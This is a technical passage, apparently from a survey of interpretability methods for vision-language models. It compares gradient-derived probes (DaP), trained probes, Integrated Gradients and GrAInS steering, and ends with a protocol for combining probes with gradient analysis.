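The probe's weight vector for "yellow" is therefore $J^\top e_{\text{yellow}}$, essentially the average gradient of the "yellow" logit with respect to the object's image tokens. The probe requires no training on labels, and the same $J$ gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary.

This formula leaves out $f$'s average, which acts as a bias towards certain words. In the colour test, it favoured "blue" over "red" by about 33 to 1, whatever the image. But without the average, open questions produced words that did not answer them, such as "taxi" for a colour, as well as correct answers in Chinese. The researchers therefore use the average only to select the 200 most plausible answer words (5,000 for object names), and rank those words by $s_t$.

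The tests of DaP used Qwen3-VL-4B and cropped photographs of labelled objects. For colour, material, shape, activity and object names, each method chose among the four most common answers, with 16 examples of each. The last row of the table covers 570 yes/no attributes, with 16 positive and 16 negative examples each. "Agreement" is how often a method gave the same answer as the model.

| Property | Trained probe: accuracy (%) | DaP: accuracy (%) | Model: accuracy (%) | Trained probe: agreement (%) | DaP: agreement (%) |
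|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 54.5 | 73.8 |
| Material | 63.6 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 82.2 |
| Shape | 51.9 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 48.9 | 73.4 |
| Activity | 80.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 80.2 | 87.9 |
| Object name | 86.8 | 78.7 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Yes/no attributes | 69.6 | 73.7 | 83.0 | 68.2 | 76.0 |

DaP has a large advantage on colour, and it also beat the trained probe on colour in four other models. With so few examples, a trained probe may learn to recognise objects instead of their colours, because objects are easier to detect. DaP avoids this because the question specifies the property, and in most cases the object too. A trained probe with thousands of labels might do much better, so the table mainly shows how useful DaP is when labels are scarce.

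On object names, the trained probe was more accurate than both DaP and the model. De Senneville and colleagues argue that DaP aims to match the model's perception rather than find the correct label, so the model's accuracy limits DaP's. But the trained probe also agreed with the model on names more often than DaP did (81.5% against 75.0%). The linear approximation seems to lose some of the information the model uses to name objects.

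DaP steered the model more reliably than the trained probes did. To change a colour, the researchers added the difference between the directions for the new and old colours to the object's image tokens. The added vector was as long as the object's average token, which is a large change. The model then named the new colour in 83.5% of cases, compared with 26.0% for the trained probe's direction and 57.0% for a probe with 256 examples per colour. When the researchers set each method's strength to succeed 40% of the time on the yes/no attributes, DaP also changed the model's name for the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the trained probe.

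A gradient points in the direction that changes an answer fastest, so it should be good at changing the answer, but this alone would not show that the model represents real yellow taxis along that direction. Pixel changes made with DaP, invisible to people, also caused a model to call an undamaged dress damaged. But DaP's directions also classify ordinary photographs, and colour steering worked almost as well (83.0%) when the question was in Chinese. Both results suggest that the directions capture more than a way to trigger one English word.

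DaP cannot replace a trained probe for finding information the model does not use. Its weights come from the model's response to a question, so it will tend to miss information that does not affect the answer.

### What the linear approximation distorts

DaP loses some information because the model's response is not linear. Qwen3-VL-4B was 95.1% accurate at judging whether a person was laughing, compared with 65.9% for DaP and 61.0% for a trained probe. A face covers only a few of a person's image tokens, so averaging all of the person's tokens may also have hidden the expression.

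Saturation affects DaP near the end of the model, where states that lead to the same word become almost identical and gradients become unreliable. Reading the result from the second-to-last layer instead of the last raised average accuracy on colour, material, shape and activity from 61.9% to 75.5%.

The approximation can also confuse meanings that the full model distinguishes. When asked to name orange-coloured objects that were not oranges, DaP answered "orange" 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the full model. DaP also cannot distinguish multi-token answers to an open question if they begin with the same token, as "riding horse" and "riding bike" do, though yes/no questions can test for each one.

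The approximation in the open-question version of DaP often misses the model's next word. In a direct test on the four common answers for each of colour, material, shape and activity, DaP's top word matched the model's only 32.1% of the time. The model's word was among DaP's top five in 64.7% of cases, and some of the mismatches were close, such as "vehicle" for "car".

### Two methods on one word-rating task

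*Real Images, Worse Judgments* runs probes and Integrated Gradients separately on the same task. Models rated how concrete a word is (1 to 5) or how easily it brings an image to mind (1 to 7). The researchers compared these ratings with people's, using about 2,100 words for each scale. Some prompts had no image, while others included a white image, random noise or a photograph retrieved for the word. The photograph should not have affected the rating, because the prompt asked about the word.

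Adding a photograph from ImageNet raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's root-mean-square error in rating abstract words from 0.77 to 1.07 and lowered it for concrete words from 1.14 to 0.82. Photographs chosen for the word tended to raise ratings, which improves accuracy for concrete words and reduces it for abstract ones. Photographs retrieved for other words did not have this consistent effect, so the content of the picture seems to matter. Fifty people who rated 500 of the words for imagery also gave higher ratings with photographs, but their accuracy fell much less than the models' did.

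The team trained ridge regressions, which are linear probes for numerical ratings, on the hidden states at every layer. They averaged the states over the text tokens, the image tokens, or both, and used ten-fold cross-validation, with shuffled ratings as a control. Without an image, the text-token probes improved with depth and then levelled off. White and noise images made little difference, but photographs made the human ratings harder to predict from the text tokens across the layers. Probes on the image tokens did poorly throughout.

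Under a causal mask, image tokens that come before the text cannot attend to the word, so a probe on them could succeed only if the photograph's content happened to indicate how concrete the word was. The poor image-token results therefore do not imply that the model failed to process the photographs.

The text-token probes may have been weaker because the model represented the word's concreteness less clearly, or because the photographs added variation that made the same information harder for a regression to find. Each probe was trained on fewer than 2,000 words, and the state had several thousand entries, so added variation could have had a large effect.

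The gradient analysis covers one word, "nature", which people rated 2.92 for concreteness on average. The researchers applied Integrated Gradients at the first layer of the language model, with only eight steps.

| Image | Model's rating | Error | Image's share of attribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 3 | 0.08 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet photograph | 5 | 2.08 | 7.8 |
| Wikimedia photograph | 5 | 2.08 | 9.9 |

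The image's share rose with the error, but the comparison has a flaw besides its small size. The target was the logit of whichever rating the model chose, so the attributions in the first two rows are for a rating of 3 and those in the last two are for a rating of 5. A better target for all four rows would be the logit for 5 minus the logit for 3, which would show directly whether the image pushed the model towards the higher rating.

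Both analyses are consistent with photographs interfering with the judgement, but neither confirms the other. The probes summarise thousands of words and average over tokens, while the attribution covers one word and one prompt. To connect them, the researchers could train a probe for concreteness at the position that produces the rating and calculate $g \cdot w$ there. This would show whether the rating responds to the concreteness that the probe detects. Comparing the probe's scores with and without a photograph would show whether it moves the state in that direction.

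### Choosing tokens with gradients and steering hidden states

GrAInS uses gradients to decide which parts of the input should define a steering direction. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, start with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, such as an accurate description of a photograph and one that mentions a missing object. The target is the difference in their log-probabilities:

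$$F(x) = \log p(y_{\text{good}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)$$

Integrated Gradients gives every image and text token a positive or negative score for this target. For vision-language models, the method takes the 20 tokens that most favour the good response and the 20 that most favour the bad one. It then masks each group separately and measures how the last position's hidden state changes at each layer $\ell$:

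$$\delta_\ell^{+} = h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x \text{ without the helpful tokens})$$

The change $\delta_\ell^{-}$ is calculated the same way for the harmful tokens. The researchers repeat this for 50 examples and use principal component analysis to find the main direction, $v_\ell^{+}$ or $v_\ell^{-}$, in each set of changes. The steering vector is $v_\ell^{+} - v_\ell^{-}$. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so this subtraction makes sense only if each component has the sign that best aligns it with the average change in its set. During generation, the method adds the vector to the hidden states and rescales each state to its original length.

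On MMHal-Bench, which measures how often a response contains hallucinated content, GrAInS lowered the rate from 0.624 to 0.514 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 0.468 to 0.442 for Gemma-3-12B. It lowered the rate from 0.523 to 0.473 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but fine-tuning a small set of added weights lowered it slightly more, to 0.461. GrAInS reduced scores on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with images, by less than one percentage point in the two models tested, while a steering method based on average hidden-state differences reduced Qwen2.5-VL's score by 17 points.

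An experiment with a text-only model tested whether the attribution scores mattered. Average accuracy on three tasks was 50.1% without steering and 52.8% when GrAInS used randomly chosen tokens. It rose to 55.4% when plain gradients chose the tokens and to 59.8% with Integrated Gradients, using only five integration steps. Most of the gain therefore depended on which tokens the method selected.

For vision-language models, the tokens came from both the image and the text. SPA-VL tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to safe responses than to unsafe ones. Without steering, LLaVA-1.6-7B did so 40.2% of the time. This rose to 46.5% with a steering vector from image tokens alone, 44.3% with one from text tokens alone, and 48.4% when the 20 tokens could come from either.

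These gains make GrAInS a useful correction, but they do not explain why the model made the original mistakes. Masking the selected tokens changes everything that depends on them, and the last position's hidden state combines many properties, so the steering vector might make the model use the photograph more or make it more cautious about mentioning objects. Repeating the steering with a grey image, as Liao and colleagues did for spatial questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

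### Four combinations of results

A study that uses both methods can test whether a probe can read a property from the model's states and whether the output is sensitive to that property. If a probe works, the dot product $g \cdot w$ of the gradient and the probe's weight vector measures sensitivity along the probe's direction. If no probe works, $w$ has little meaning, but researchers can still multiply the gradient by the difference between the states for two matched images, which gives the attribution patching score for the whole change.

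| Probe result | Gradient result | Explanations that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Sensitive | The model uses the property. Alternatively, the probe's direction overlaps with another property that affects the output, or the effect holds only for small changes. |
| Readable | Not sensitive | The model does not use the property at this point. Alternatively, the response is saturated, the probe's direction differs from the one along which the property changes, or later positions have already copied the information. |
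| Not readable | Sensitive | The probe is too weak, has too few examples or needs several tokens at once. Alternatively, the matched images also differ in something else that affects the output. |
| Not readable | Not sensitive | The information is absent. Alternatively, it is elsewhere in the model, or a weak probe and a saturated response have both hidden it. |

The second row is the one researchers most often call "encoded but unused". Saturation can produce this result even when the property determines the answer. Averaging gradients over points between the two matched images makes this less likely.

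A property that a probe can read may also fail to affect the answer because it is in the wrong form. Lee and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy with low logit-lens accuracy this way. A gradient measured at an earlier layer includes the effect of the layers between there and the output, so it can detect whether they convert the information into a usable form.

A multilayer probe is a natural next test for results in the third row. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes concepts that are absent from a language model's hidden states from those present in a nonlinear form. Steering with the difference of averages fails in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from failed steering which one applies.

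### A protocol for a combined study

The following steps avoid most of the problems above and require only an open-weight model and a set of edited images.

1. **Make matched images.** Change only the property of interest, for example by recolouring a taxi, and ask the same question about both versions. Keep both images of a pair in the same data split.

2. **Use the same layer and position for both methods.** Train the probe on a particular hidden state and calculate the gradient of the logit difference at that state. If the probe reads an average over image tokens, add up the gradients of those tokens, because shifting the average by a given vector means shifting every token by it. If the probe uses standardised entries, divide its weights by the entries' standard deviations to express them in the model's own units.

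3. **Compare more than one direction.** Calculate $g \cdot w$ for the probe's weights and $g \cdot \Delta\mu$ for the difference between the class averages. If they disagree, the probe may be correcting for unrelated variation, and $\Delta\mu$ is usually a better guide to what happens when the property changes.

4. **Run controls for each method.** Test the probe on random labels and on the question without the image. Compare $g \cdot w$ with the values for many random directions of the same length, and retrain the probe on different subsets to see whether its direction is stable.

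5. **Check the prediction by patching.** With $w$ scaled to length 1, replace only the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h_A + \big((h_B - h_A) \cdot w\big)\,w$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the states for the two matched images. If the red taxi's state is 3 units lower along $w$ than the yellow taxi's and $g \cdot w = 2$, the gradient predicts that the logit difference will fall by 6. Running the rest of the model from $h'$ gives the actual change, which can be compared with this prediction, with the effect of steps of the same length in random directions, and with the effect of replacing the whole state. If replacing the whole state changes the answer but replacing this part does not, the model depends on a difference between the images that the probe's direction does not capture.
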